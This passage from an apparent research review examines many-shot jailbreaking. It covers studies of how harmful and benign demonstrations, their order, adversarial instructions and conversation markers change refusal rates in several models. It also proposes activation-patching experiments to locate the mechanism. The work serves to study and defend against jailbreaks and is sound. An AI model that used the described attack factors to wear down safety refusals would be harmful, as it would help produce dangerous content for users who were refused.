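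The same result is evidence against long context being the whole explanation. Prompts with the same number of demonstrations were roughly equal in length, yet three of the four models responded to what the demonstrations contained. This applies only to the lengths that Dai and Patel tested. Each demonstration was cut at 2,000 characters, so 128 of them come to at most about 64,000 tokens, assuming a typical four characters per token.

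The main tests drew their benign demonstrations from UltraChat, the least closely matched of the three benign pools. When harmless rewrites of the harmful requests were used instead, the results for Llama, OLMo and Gemma held, but the test no longer rejected the total-count hypothesis for GPT-OSS-20B at any total. Dai and Patel attribute this to the model's robustness: neither kind of demonstration affects it much, so there is little difference to detect. That is plausible, but it means that only the less closely matched pools support their conclusion that all four models distinguish benign from harmful demonstrations in the case of GPT-OSS-20B. The small difference seen with UltraChat could reflect subject or style rather than harmfulness.

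### Adding benign demonstrations

Dai and Patel next fixed N_h at 8, 16 or 32 and varied N_b. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of compliance:

log(P/(1−P)) = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of benign demonstrations. A value of zero fits the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the count, each additional benign demonstration has a smaller effect than the one before.

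The table gives β₂ for the four models and for two earlier versions of OLMo. The last column uses β₂ to show what a compliance rate of 50% would become if the experimenter added 31 benign demonstrations to a prompt that had none, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | β₂ | p-value | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | below 0.001 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | below 0.001 | 33% |
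| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | 53% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | −0.012 | 0.11 | 49% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | below 0.001 | 58% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after preference optimisation | −0.011 | 0.13 | 49% |

Benign demonstrations clearly reduced harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma but had no detectable effect on the final OLMo model. The increase in GPT-OSS-20B is tiny. Its compliance rate without demonstrations was about 10%, and a coefficient of 0.032 would raise that to 11%. The p-value for this increase is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the regression treats repeated answers to the same requests as independent.

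All these coefficients come from UltraChat demonstrations. Dai and Patel used the matched rewrites only to retest the total-count hypothesis and report no coefficients for them, so it is unknown whether the dilution in Llama and Gemma would persist with more closely matched demonstrations.

Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful dialogue leads Llama and Gemma to infer a "helpful and harmless" assistant, which reinforces refusal. With 64 demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with none, so in Llama, at least, the benign dialogues seem to have pushed towards refusal. A simpler explanation, that benign demonstrations compete with harmful ones for attention, doesn't account for this drop, because such competition could only cancel the effect of the harmful demonstrations. In the toy model from Anil and colleagues' appendix, for example,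 one head averages over all the demonstrations, so adding 32 benign ones to 32 harmful ones would halve the harmful contribution.

The theory that Zhang and colleagues propose, in which each demonstration is evidence about the model's mode, also covers mixed prompts. If a share r of k demonstrations is harmful, then

P(harmful mode) = σ(log(λ/(1−λ)) + k·(r·a − (1−r)·b))

where a is the average evidence from a harmful demonstration and b is the average counter-evidence from a safe one. Zhang and colleagues take b to be positive, which is reasonable for their safe demonstrations, since they describe these as refusals. For an assistant helping with a recipe, b could have either sign. Dilution corresponds to a positive b, the harmful-count hypothesis to a b of zero, and amplification to a negative b. A formula that can accommodate all four models by changing one number gains little support from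 fitting any of them.

### The effect of training stages

The developers of OLMo publish versions of the model from intermediate stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see at which stage the effect of benign demonstrations changed. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation then trains it to favour the better of two answers. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

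After supervised fine-tuning alone, benign demonstrations, in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests, made OLMo more likely to help with dangerous ones, as one would expect if it had partly learned a general rule of compliance. The effect disappeared after preference optimisation and did not return after reinforcement learning, which lowered compliance overall.

Dai and Patel call preference optimisation "the critical training stage", which is a strong claim to base on one model family. The change has at least two possible explanations. Training may have separated the model's internal representations of harmful compliance and ordinary helpfulness. Or the representations may have remained as entangled as before, while stronger refusal masked the model's general willingness to help in its answers. Dai and Patel say that whether the representations separated "remains an open question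 for mechanistic follow-up".

### The order of the demonstrations

Demonstrations have more influence when they are close to the final request. Dai and Patel arranged 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations in five different orders. Compliance was highest when all the harmful ones came last, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where order made little difference. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle, with benign ones on both sides, gave nearly the same result as putting them first. Compliance apparently depended on whether any harmful demonstrations were near the request.

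The effect of order depended on how many demonstrations were harmful. When only 16 of the 64 were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% in the other orders. When 48 were harmful, alternating harmful and benign demonstrations produced slightly more compliance than putting the harmful ones last, probably because some harmful demonstrations were still near the request.

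This recency effect can't explain the dilution result. In the regression experiments, the benign demonstrations came before the harmful ones, so adding benign dialogues did not move the harmful ones further from the request.

Ordinary in-context learning is also sensitive to order, so we would expect the recency effect if the mechanism were shared. But two separate mechanisms might both favour recent text, since many attention heads do. A sharper test would use demonstrations in the same five orders to teach a harmless habit, such as answering in Finnish, and compare the changes in log-odds. If Gemma were much more sensitive to order than OLMo for the harmless habit as well, the similarity would be harder to attribute to chance. Dai and Patel did not measure a benign task in this way.

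### Copying a format without complying

Dai and Patel came closest to a benign comparator task when they put "Answer:" at the start of every demonstrated response. A second version used a phrase agreeing to help. In both, they measured separately whether the model copied the phrase and whether it complied.

Llama learned the format far more readily than it learned to comply. It began 86% to 92% of its replies with "Answer:" whatever the share of harmful demonstrations, while its compliance rate changed by between −10.5 and +17 percentage points. It also began 86.9% of its refusals that way. By contrast, Gemma's compliance rate rose by 34 to 42 points, but it used the neutral opening in less than 3% of its replies. It copied the agreeable opening in 52.1% of the replies where it complied and only 0.1% of those where it refused. OLMo was between these two models, and GPT-OSS-20B gave its standard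 refusal and copied almost nothing.

Dai and Patel attribute the contrast to refusal, with Gemma dropping the demonstrated format when it refuses and Llama keeping it. This can't fully explain Gemma's behaviour, because Gemma complied with more than half of the harmful requests in the matching tests without a fixed opening. It must also have left out "Answer:" in most of its compliant replies, unless that opening somehow made it refuse far more often. Gemma may just strongly tend to begin replies in its own way.

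The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's introduction that format copying and compliance are "governed by different mechanisms". Llama learns format without much compliance, and Gemma learns compliance without much format, but a double dissociation requires both patterns in the same model. Two models that learn from demonstrations in the same way could differ like this if one had a stronger tendency to refuse and the other had a stronger tendency to start its replies in a particular way.

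Format and compliance also influence each other. Adding the agreeable opening to the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the opening may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted its usual way of complying. They leave identifying the circuits behind dilution and amplification to future interpretability work.

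### Evidence that length matters more than content

Kim and colleagues, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful question-and-answer pairs, benign pairs, essays or meaningless text, and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests. Benign or meaningless text could weaken refusals about as much as harmful examples of the same length, and sometimes more. They argue that context length is the main factor and that examples of any kind make the model generally more likely to respond. For question-and-answer pairs, this is close to the total-count hypothesis that Dai and Patel rejected.

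In their main comparisons, Kim and colleagues began every prompt with an adversarial instruction meant to make the model set aside its safety rules. Harmless examples are not a neutral control in such a prompt, because they may look like replies from an assistant that has accepted the instruction. With an ordinary instruction, models complied with at most 10% of requests after harmful examples until the prompt approached 128,000 tokens. At that length, compliance ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B never complied once the prompt contained any examples. Kim and colleagues report no comparison of harmful, harmless and meaningless text under the ordinary instruction, which would best isolate the effect of length.

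The layout of the examples may also have mattered. Kim and colleagues describe a plain template with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, whereas Dai and Patel used real conversation turns. Mitigation experiments by Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that layout can have a large effect. On one harmful dataset, 48 demonstrations led to inappropriate answers about 45% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B's own turn markers, but only about 1% of the time with made-up markers. Llama may hardly have treated Kim and colleagues' harmful examples as a conversation, which would help explain why they worked no better than filler.

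Differences in the data could have widened the gap:

- Kim and colleagues took their harmful examples from public datasets and suggest that unfamiliar examples might work better. Models may have met the public ones during safety training. Dai and Patel also started from public requests, but had a model write new answers.
- Kim and colleagues kept only requests that the models refused when asked directly. Dai and Patel kept all of theirs, including borderline ones that a small influence might tip towards compliance.
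- With 50 requests, each one accounts for 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues shuffled the examples five times, which shows how much their order matters but not how the results would change with other requests.
- Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in both studies, and Kim and colleagues' longest prompts were at least twice as long as Dai and Patel's.

Their own results also show that length is only part of the explanation. At the maximum length, different kinds of text produced very different compliance rates in the same model, and the most effective kind varied between models. With the adversarial instruction, compliance often peaked after only a few examples, then fell, and in some models rose again near the limit. A peak at around 1,000 tokens is too early to be a long-context effect. The late rise could be one, but it may also be that many harmful examples are needed to overcome refusal.

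*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on length. The study added up to 200,000 tokens of harmless padding to harmful tasks given to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. With random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half the starting rate according to the results. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

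Length can therefore change refusal without any demonstrations, but the change may not concern safety. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on benign tasks too, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The padding also came between the task and the answer, whereas many-shot prompts put the request last. Because length raises refusal in some models and lowers it in others, experimenters need to run the neutral-text control on each model they test.

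### Reducing the attack by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken harmful in-context learning while leaving some benign learning intact, which is another kind of behavioural evidence. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, two judge models rated the replies of Llama-3.1-8B after 48 demonstrations. On the harmful dataset mentioned above, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98% after fine-tuning. For demonstrations of an insulting assistant, it rose from 3–4% to at least 97%.

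The main test of benign learning was the odd-or-even task, with 1 to 64 examples of 16-digit strings. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original. The task is a suitable comparison because the examples improve performance, but it is only one task, and it resembles the number-sequence tasks in the training data. The result can't show that the model can still learn a new writing style or an unusual way of behaving in conversation from examples.

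The other benign measures provide less evidence about in-context learning. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance. On OR-Bench, it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before. A model could pass both tests without learning anything from demonstrations. When the judges compared replies at the end of long benign conversations, they preferred the original model, in one case by 52% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style, such as fewer explanations and lists.

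A number task might also fail to reveal damage to harmless learning from dialogue, such as switching to Finnish. The number-sequence tasks in the training data put all their examples inside one user message, while half of the attacks used real conversation turns. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to give less weight to what the assistant did in earlier turns, which would weaken harmless learning from those turns too.

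Even better benign tests would not rule out the possibility that training may have added a refusal response on top of a shared learning mechanism. This could also explain the flatter learning curve: if the push towards refusal grew with each harmful demonstration, it would offset the growing effect of the examples, even though the shared mechanism still worked as before. Training could also make heads that were previously used for both harmful and benign learning specialise in one or the other, so that the fine-tuned model had separate mechanisms that the original lacked.

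To learn about the original model, an experimenter has to intervene without retraining it. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this by adding vectors to the model's activations, mostly ones intended to help it tell the user's text from its own. The intervention was either too weak to stop the attack or disrupted both the attack and normal use of the context. This is only weak evidence that the two share a mechanism, because a large enough change to the residual stream will disrupt almost anything.

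### What behaviour alone cannot decide

A single learning process can produce a large difference between harmful and benign learning if the two behaviours start at different rates. Suppose a set of demonstrations multiplies the odds of whatever it demonstrates by 64. A harmless habit that the model shows 12% of the time will rise to 90%. Harmful compliance that starts at 0.25%, because safety training makes the model refuse, will rise only to 14%. Someone who saw only the final rates might conclude that the model learns harmless habits much more easily, although the demonstrations multiplied the odds of both behaviours by the same factor.

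Log-odds would reveal the similarity in this example, but not if refusal is a separate step that replaces the answer. The model might then learn the harmful pattern fully and still refuse almost every time. Kim and colleagues found something like this in Llama-3.1-8B. As they added harmful examples, the model assigned steadily higher probability to prewritten harmful responses, but its actual compliance rate stayed close to zero. They therefore distrust probability as a measure of attack success. The result is also consistent with a model that keeps learning the harmful pattern while still refusing. However, the probability of a prewritten response depends mostly on its later words, which are easier to predict once the answer has begun. The model may have learned the style of the harmful answers without becoming any more likely to start one.

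The same ambiguity affects a proposed defence. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a harmful request as they increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 1 to 16. The state moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of benign ones. Adding one example of a refusal after the request made the attack much less successful. They describe the drift as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning, which the refusal example counteracts with an update in the opposite direction.

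The refusal example might instead reactivate a separate refusal step and leave everything the model learned from the harmful demonstrations in place. Or it might work mainly because it comes last, since recent demonstrations strongly influence these models. The model would refuse under any of these explanations, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. An experimenter would have to change the internal state that carries the demonstrated pattern without changing the one that carries refusal, and then do the reverse.

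## Activation patching between harmful and benign prompts

Suppose 64 harmful demonstrations lead a model to answer a request that it refuses after 64 neutral ones. Both prompts end with the same request, so the demonstrations must create some difference inside the model that changes the answer. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into the other, can show where that difference is.

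No published study appears to have patched activations between harmful and benign demonstrations. Researchers developed the method on harmless tasks, such as recalling facts or translating words, and its use on many-shot jailbreaking remains a proposal.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual steps. For harmful demonstrations they would be:

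1. Run the model on the donor prompt (harmful demonstrations, then a test request) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt (neutral demonstrations in the same format, then the same request) and score the outcome.
3. Choose a site, meaning a layer, a token position and a component such as one attention head's output.
4. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite the activation at that site with the saved one. Later layers then compute from the altered state.
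5. Score the outcome again, and repeat for other sites and other requests.

Three scores are needed to judge a patch: the donor's, the recipient's before patching (the baseline) and the patched one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the two prompts:

recovery = (patched − recipient baseline) / (donor − recipient baseline)

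In a hypothetical example, the log-odds of compliance are −3.0 for the recipient, +2.0 for the donor and −0.5 after the patch. Recovery is (−0.5 + 3.0) / (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.5, so the patch reproduces half the effect of the harmful demonstrations.

Recovery can exceed 1. A patch that pushed the score to +7.0 would have a recovery of 2, even though the score would be as far from the donor's as it was without the patch. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) penalises overshooting by using a different measure, 1 − |intended change − actual change| / |intended change|, which would be zero here.

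### Choosing the layer and position

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large pieces first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to single attention heads later. The last token before the reply is a natural first position to patch because the model predicts the first word of its answer there, and the two prompts line up at that token even if their demonstrations differ in length.

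Patching the final layer will fully recover that first word whatever the mechanism, because the patch copies everything the model uses to predict it. The layer where recovery begins to rise is more informative. If that is around layer 12 for both harmful compliance and answering in Finnish, the two may share a route, but if it is layer 12 for one and layer 25 for the other, at least part of the route differs. Experimenters should test every layer, since *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* cites 2024 work in which the influence of false or harmful demonstrations emerged in late layers.

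High recovery at layer 12 doesn't mean that layer 12 produced the effect, because the residual stream there also contains the outputs of all earlier layers. Patching the outputs of individual heads can separate their contributions. Patching several layers together is riskier because it can make a weak result look sharply localised. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of adjacent MLP layers, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

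### When donor and recipient perform different tasks

The recovery formula only works if the same score is meaningful in both runs. If the donor's demonstrations teach the model to answer in Finnish and the recipient prompt requests help with fraud, a Finnish score and a compliance score have no common scale. Scoring both runs on compliance doesn't solve this, because the Finnish demonstrations may not change compliance, and the formula's denominator would then be close to zero.

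The experimenter can instead score every run on the recipient's task and use that task's own demonstrations as the reference. Let Y(d) be the recipient's score after a patch from donor d. Then

transfer = [Y(other task) − Y(control)] / [Y(same task) − Y(control)]

The control donor contains demonstrations of an unrelated benign task. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are −0.5 after patching from harmful demonstrations, −2.0 after patching from Finnish demonstrations and −2.5 after patching from the control. Relative to the control, the Finnish patch raises the log-odds by 0.5 and the harmful patch raises them by 2.0, so the transfer is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. Li and colleagues use a similar ratio, with random sets of heads as the control, and calculate it only where the denominator is large enough to be meaningful.

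The donor's final request can also affect the result. If the Finnish donor ends with a question about recipes, its last residual stream encodes that the request is harmless. Copying that whole state into the fraud prompt may erase the signs of harm, and the model may comply even though nothing it learned from the demonstrations was transferred. Ending the Finnish donor with the fraud request avoids this problem, but the donor's state may then carry a decision to refuse. In both cases, the control donor must end with the same request as the donor it is compared with, so that the subtraction removes most of the request's effect.

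### Four transfers and three controls

The full design patches harmful and benign donors into harmful and benign recipients. Both kinds of recipient start with neutral demonstrations.

| | Harmful recipient, scored on compliance | Benign recipient, scored on the comparator task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful donor | Tests whether the site carries the attack | Tests whether harmful learning can stand in for benign learning |
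| Benign donor | Tests whether benign learning can stand in for harmful learning | Tests whether the site carries the comparator task |

The other transfers are interpretable only if the same-task transfers work. If a harmful donor doesn't raise compliance in a harmful recipient, the patch did not capture what the model learned.

A failed transfer between tasks is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A state that encodes "answer in Finnish" should not make a model help with fraud, even if the same attention heads carry both kinds of learning. A successful transfer would be more informative, because it might mean that both states contain something general, such as "do what the assistant did earlier, not what you usually do". To see how much transfer to expect, the experimenter should also patch between two benign tasks that override trained habits, such as answering in Finnish and ending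 every reply with a sentence count.

Three control donors help to rule out simpler explanations:

- Demonstrations of an unrelated benign task in the same dialogue format, which are the main control.
- Shuffled demonstrations. These remove the pattern in a labelling task, but with harmful dialogues they only test whether the answers need to fit the requests.
- Text of the same length with no dialogue in it. To test the long-context hypothesis, the recipient must be short, because a long recipient would already include any effect of length in its baseline.

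*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. The table gives the pattern each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Same-task transfers | Transfers between tasks | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Both work at the same layers, positions and heads | Beat the control by about as much as transfers between two benign tasks | Little effect |
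| Shared learning, separate refusal | Both carry the demonstrated pattern at the same sites, but compliance rises fully only if the patch also changes refusal | General parts of the pattern transfer; patches at refusal sites affect only harmful requests | Donors ending in a harmless request may raise compliance at refusal sites |
| Separate mechanisms | Both work, but at different sites | No better than the control | Little effect |
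| Long context alone | The benign transfer works; a long harmful donor raises compliance in a short recipient | A benign donor of equal length raises compliance as much as a harmful one | So does text of equal length with no dialogue |

Experimenters can average donor activations over many requests or use a separate donor for each request. Averaging tests whether one fixed vector can produce the effect. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that work on task vectors and function vectors does not by itself distinguish a fixed task direction from a change that depends on the input. If harmful transfer works only with a separate donor for each request, the model has probably not formed one general "comply" vector.

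### Scoring heads and building function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, turned patching into a way of ranking heads. They gave a model ten demonstrations of a task such as finding antonyms and kept only the prompts that it completed correctly. For each head j, they averaged its output a at the last token over the N prompts for task t:

ā_j(t) = (1/N) · Σ a_j(prompt i)

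They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and set head j's output to its average from the intact prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

CIE_j = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head j set to ā_j(t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the model gives "blue" a probability of 10% after shuffled colour demonstrations, and 16% once one head's output is replaced, that head's effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over prompts and tasks, selected the set A of heads with the largest averages, and added up those heads' outputs for one task to get its function vector:

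v(t) = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the heads j in A

Function vectors are built from the same set of heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs change. Building them this way assumes that tasks share components but have different representations.

The vectors work well on simple tasks. Todd and colleagues built them from 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Adding the vector a third of the way through the layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no demonstrations, and from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled demonstrations. Adding the average of the whole residual stream, which contains much more than those ten heads' outputs, gave only 9.5% and 79.5%. These figures cover only test words that the model got right after ten unshuffled demonstrations. The vectors had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that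 they trigger a computation in the layers that follow instead of supplying the answer.

Vectors also tend to work better on tasks the model can already do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models and found that their success correlated strongly with the model's accuracy before any vector was added (r between 0.72 and 0.87). A comparator task that the model can barely perform may therefore transfer poorly even if it shares a mechanism with the attack.

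### Davidson and colleagues' comparison of demonstrations and instructions

Davidson and colleagues adapted this method to compare instructions with demonstrations. They covered about 50 simple tasks and selected the 20 highest-scoring heads in each condition. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is well above chance. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. Important heads tend to cluster in certain layers, which would raise the expected overlap somewhat, but probably not to 4 or 7.

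They also tested each set of heads in the other condition. They borrowed this method from brain imaging, where researchers use one experiment to locate a region and another to record its activity. The table gives the causal scores for the base Llama-3.1-8B model, in units of 0.001 probability.

| | Prompts with demonstrations | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Heads chosen with demonstrations | 13.6 | 0.95 |
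| Heads chosen with instructions | 3.1 | 2.85 |

Instruction heads scored 3.1 on demonstrations, while demonstration heads scored 0.95 on instructions. Function vectors showed a similar asymmetry. Vectors built from instruction heads and demonstration activations mostly lost less accuracy than those built from demonstration heads and instruction activations, except in the base models on shuffled prompts. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, whereas demonstrations rely on heads that are less useful for instructions.

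The direction of the asymmetry in causal scores depends on the scale. On demonstrations, instruction heads reach 23% of the demonstration heads' score, while on instructions, demonstration heads reach 33% of the instruction heads' score. On this relative scale, the asymmetry reverses in all four reported models. The paper argues that larger effects in demonstration prompts can't explain the asymmetry, because the median head scores higher with instructions. But the median head has almost no effect in either condition, and the comparison concerns the top 20 heads.

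Their controls are worth copying. Vectors built from unrelated heads, or from the lowest-scoring heads, left accuracy at or below the baseline. Adding a demonstration vector and an instruction vector together generally worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

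### Applying the design to harmful and benign demonstrations

Replacing the two conditions with harmful and benign demonstrations would directly test whether harmful and benign in-context learning share heads, but nobody appears to have run this experiment. The experimenter would rank heads separately for several categories of harmful request and several comparator tasks, because a ranking from a single task may pick out heads specific to that task. They would use demonstrations of an unrelated benign task instead of shuffled prompts, and measure the change in log-odds instead of the change in probability.

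The number of heads shared by harmful and benign prompts is hard to interpret without a baseline. Davidson and colleagues found only 4 to 7 shared heads even when the task was the same and only the prompting differed. Splitting the harmful prompts in half and ranking the heads on each half would show how repeatable the ranking is. Comparing two groups of benign tasks would show how much overlap to expect from different tasks. If the harmful halves share 16 of 20 heads, the benign groups share 14, and the harmful and benign sets share 13, harmful learning looks like learning any other task, but it wouldn't if the harmful and benign sets shared only 5.

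The experimenter would then build four vectors, combining either set of heads with activations from either kind of prompt. The most useful vector takes the benign heads' activations on harmful prompts. If it raises compliance nearly as much as the vector from the harmful heads, the heads that serve benign learning must also carry the harmful pattern. This test is fairer to the sharing hypotheses than a transfer between tasks because it doesn't require a Finnish vector to produce compliance. The experimenter would need to divide each score by the score that condition's own heads achieve, or the result could depend on scale, as it does for instructions. Two other controls are adding the same vector twice and replacing one set of heads with random heads from the same layers.

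Todd and colleagues keep only prompts that the model completes correctly. Here, the experimenter would keep only requests that the model answers after harmful demonstrations, which may favour mild or borderline requests. The experimenter should report how many requests this excludes and apply a similar rule to the benign tasks. A bigger uncertainty is whether ten or twenty heads can carry the effect across an answer of several paragraphs, since function vectors have mostly been tested on single-word answers.

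Chen and colleagues observed that the model's internal state drifted as harmful demonstrations accumulated. Patching could also test whether this drift is enough to cause compliance, by copying the shifted state into a prompt without harmful demonstrations. Repeating the test with benign demonstrations would show whether the drift is specific to harmful ones.

### Three ways of scoring the outcome

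Scoring only the first token of the reply takes the least compute, which matters when there are a thousand heads to test. The score is the logit of a typical compliant answer's first token minus the logit of a typical refusal's first token. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda prefer this difference to a probability, partly because it is unaffected by heads that raise both logits equally.

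Measuring a patch's effect in probabilities can also miss a head that works against an answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 in the recipient run. No patch could lower that by more than 0.03, and the probability score missed one of two heads known to suppress the right name. Heads that suppress harmful answers would be just as hard to find this way in a model that complies 0.4% of the time. Using probabilities also changes the size of a recovery. The invented log-odds of −3.0, +2.0 and −0.5 correspond to compliance rates of 5%, 88% and 38%, which give a recovery of 0.40 instead of the 0.5 calculated from log-odds.

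Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model will shrink the logit difference by pushing the scores closer together. If the recipient run firmly refuses before the patch, this looks like recovery, so the experimenter should check that the score for complying rises, not only that the score for refusing falls. The first token can also mislead, since "I" may begin either a refusal or an answer.

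Another option is to measure the log-probability of a fixed, prewritten answer. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B showed that this score can rise steadily while the model keeps refusing. Scoring the first few tokens separately from the rest would show whether a patch makes the model more likely to begin the answer or only to continue it.

Judging full responses is the slowest method but comes closest to measuring what matters. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of jailbreak failures for patching research, counts a response as harmful only if it gives actionable help, and excludes vague or low-quality answers. This rule suits patching better than Dai and Patel's, which counted everything except refusals, because a model damaged by patching may write nonsense that is neither a refusal nor help. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for exploring and say that all-or-nothing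 scores can suit confirmation. An experimenter could therefore use logit differences to find sites, then check them by judging full responses to new requests.

When the model generates a full response, the experimenter must decide how long to keep patching. A patch at only the last prompt token tests whether the transferred state can start a harmful answer, but the rest of the reply can still draw on the neutral demonstrations in the prompt. Testing whether the state can sustain a harmful answer requires repeating the patch at each newly generated token. Todd and colleagues added their vectors at these tokens as well as at the last prompt token.

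### Separating format from compliance

Patching from a harmful donor prompt may transfer the format of the demonstrated answers without making the model comply. If every demonstrated answer begins with "Sure", the patch may only make the model more likely to begin with "Sure", and a first-token score would count that as compliance. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode which words are likely answers, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

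An experimenter can separate the effects of format and compliance by building four kinds of donor prompt from harmful requests. In each, the assistant either complies or refuses, and its answers either begin with an arbitrary marker, such as "Answer:", or don't. After each patch, the experimenter scores the marker and compliance separately. A site carries format if both marked donors transfer the marker and none of the four donors changes compliance. It carries compliance if the compliant donors raise compliance both with and without the marker. If learning is shared and refusal is separate, patching some sites should make the model begin its refusals with the marker, much as Llama did in Dai and Patel's behavioural tests.

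Another useful check is to give the donor and recipient different speaker tags. When Todd and colleagues added their vectors to prompts in 20 new templates with no demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, so for simple word tasks much of the content transfers even when the layout changes. If the Finnish habit still transfers between different tags but harmful compliance does not, the harmful donor may have been transferring mostly layout.

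### States that the model never normally reaches

Some researchers corrupt the recipient prompt by adding random noise to its tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of patching MLP layers on factual recall two to five times as high as swapping did. In GPT-2 small, attention heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence normally gave the right name 58% of their attention. After a swap, these heads worked as before with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they gave one name 26% of their attention and the other 21%. The noise had removed the relevant information but also disrupted the mechanism under study. This is a further reason to use demonstrations of an unrelated task, rather than nonsense text, as the neutral prompt.

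Using natural prompts doesn't completely remove the problem, because a patch can combine natural parts into an unnatural whole. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with points inside a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, as far as r√2 from the centre. This departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts. Patching a signal from a harmful dialogue into a recipe question could do this, and getting the expected answer would then be misleading.

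Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four models that were inactive on all the test prompts but could be triggered by interventions. Measuring the distance from an altered state to its nearest natural neighbours didn't help. On a pronoun task, this measure did worse than guessing in every model, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to the natural states than other successes did. Liu and Chen also held later neurons within their normal ranges to see whether the answer changed. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

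The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task when Liu and Chen used a trained search that they had barred from using the genuine signal. Trained searches also tended to find the planted pathways, so copying activations directly is the safer starting point for comparing harmful and benign prompts.

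### Enough to cause compliance, or needed for it

Patching a state from a harmful prompt into a neutral one tests whether that state is sufficient for compliance. Patching a state from a neutral prompt into a harmful one tests whether the original state is necessary for compliance. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different answers.

Suppose a model complies only if it has learned the harmful pattern and its refusal signal is weak. Copying just one of these states into a neutral prompt changes nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both. The necessity test detects both, because replacing either one in the harmful prompt restores refusal. If instead two heads each carry the harmful pattern and either is enough for compliance, the sufficiency test detects both heads, but the necessity test detects neither because replacing one leaves the other working.

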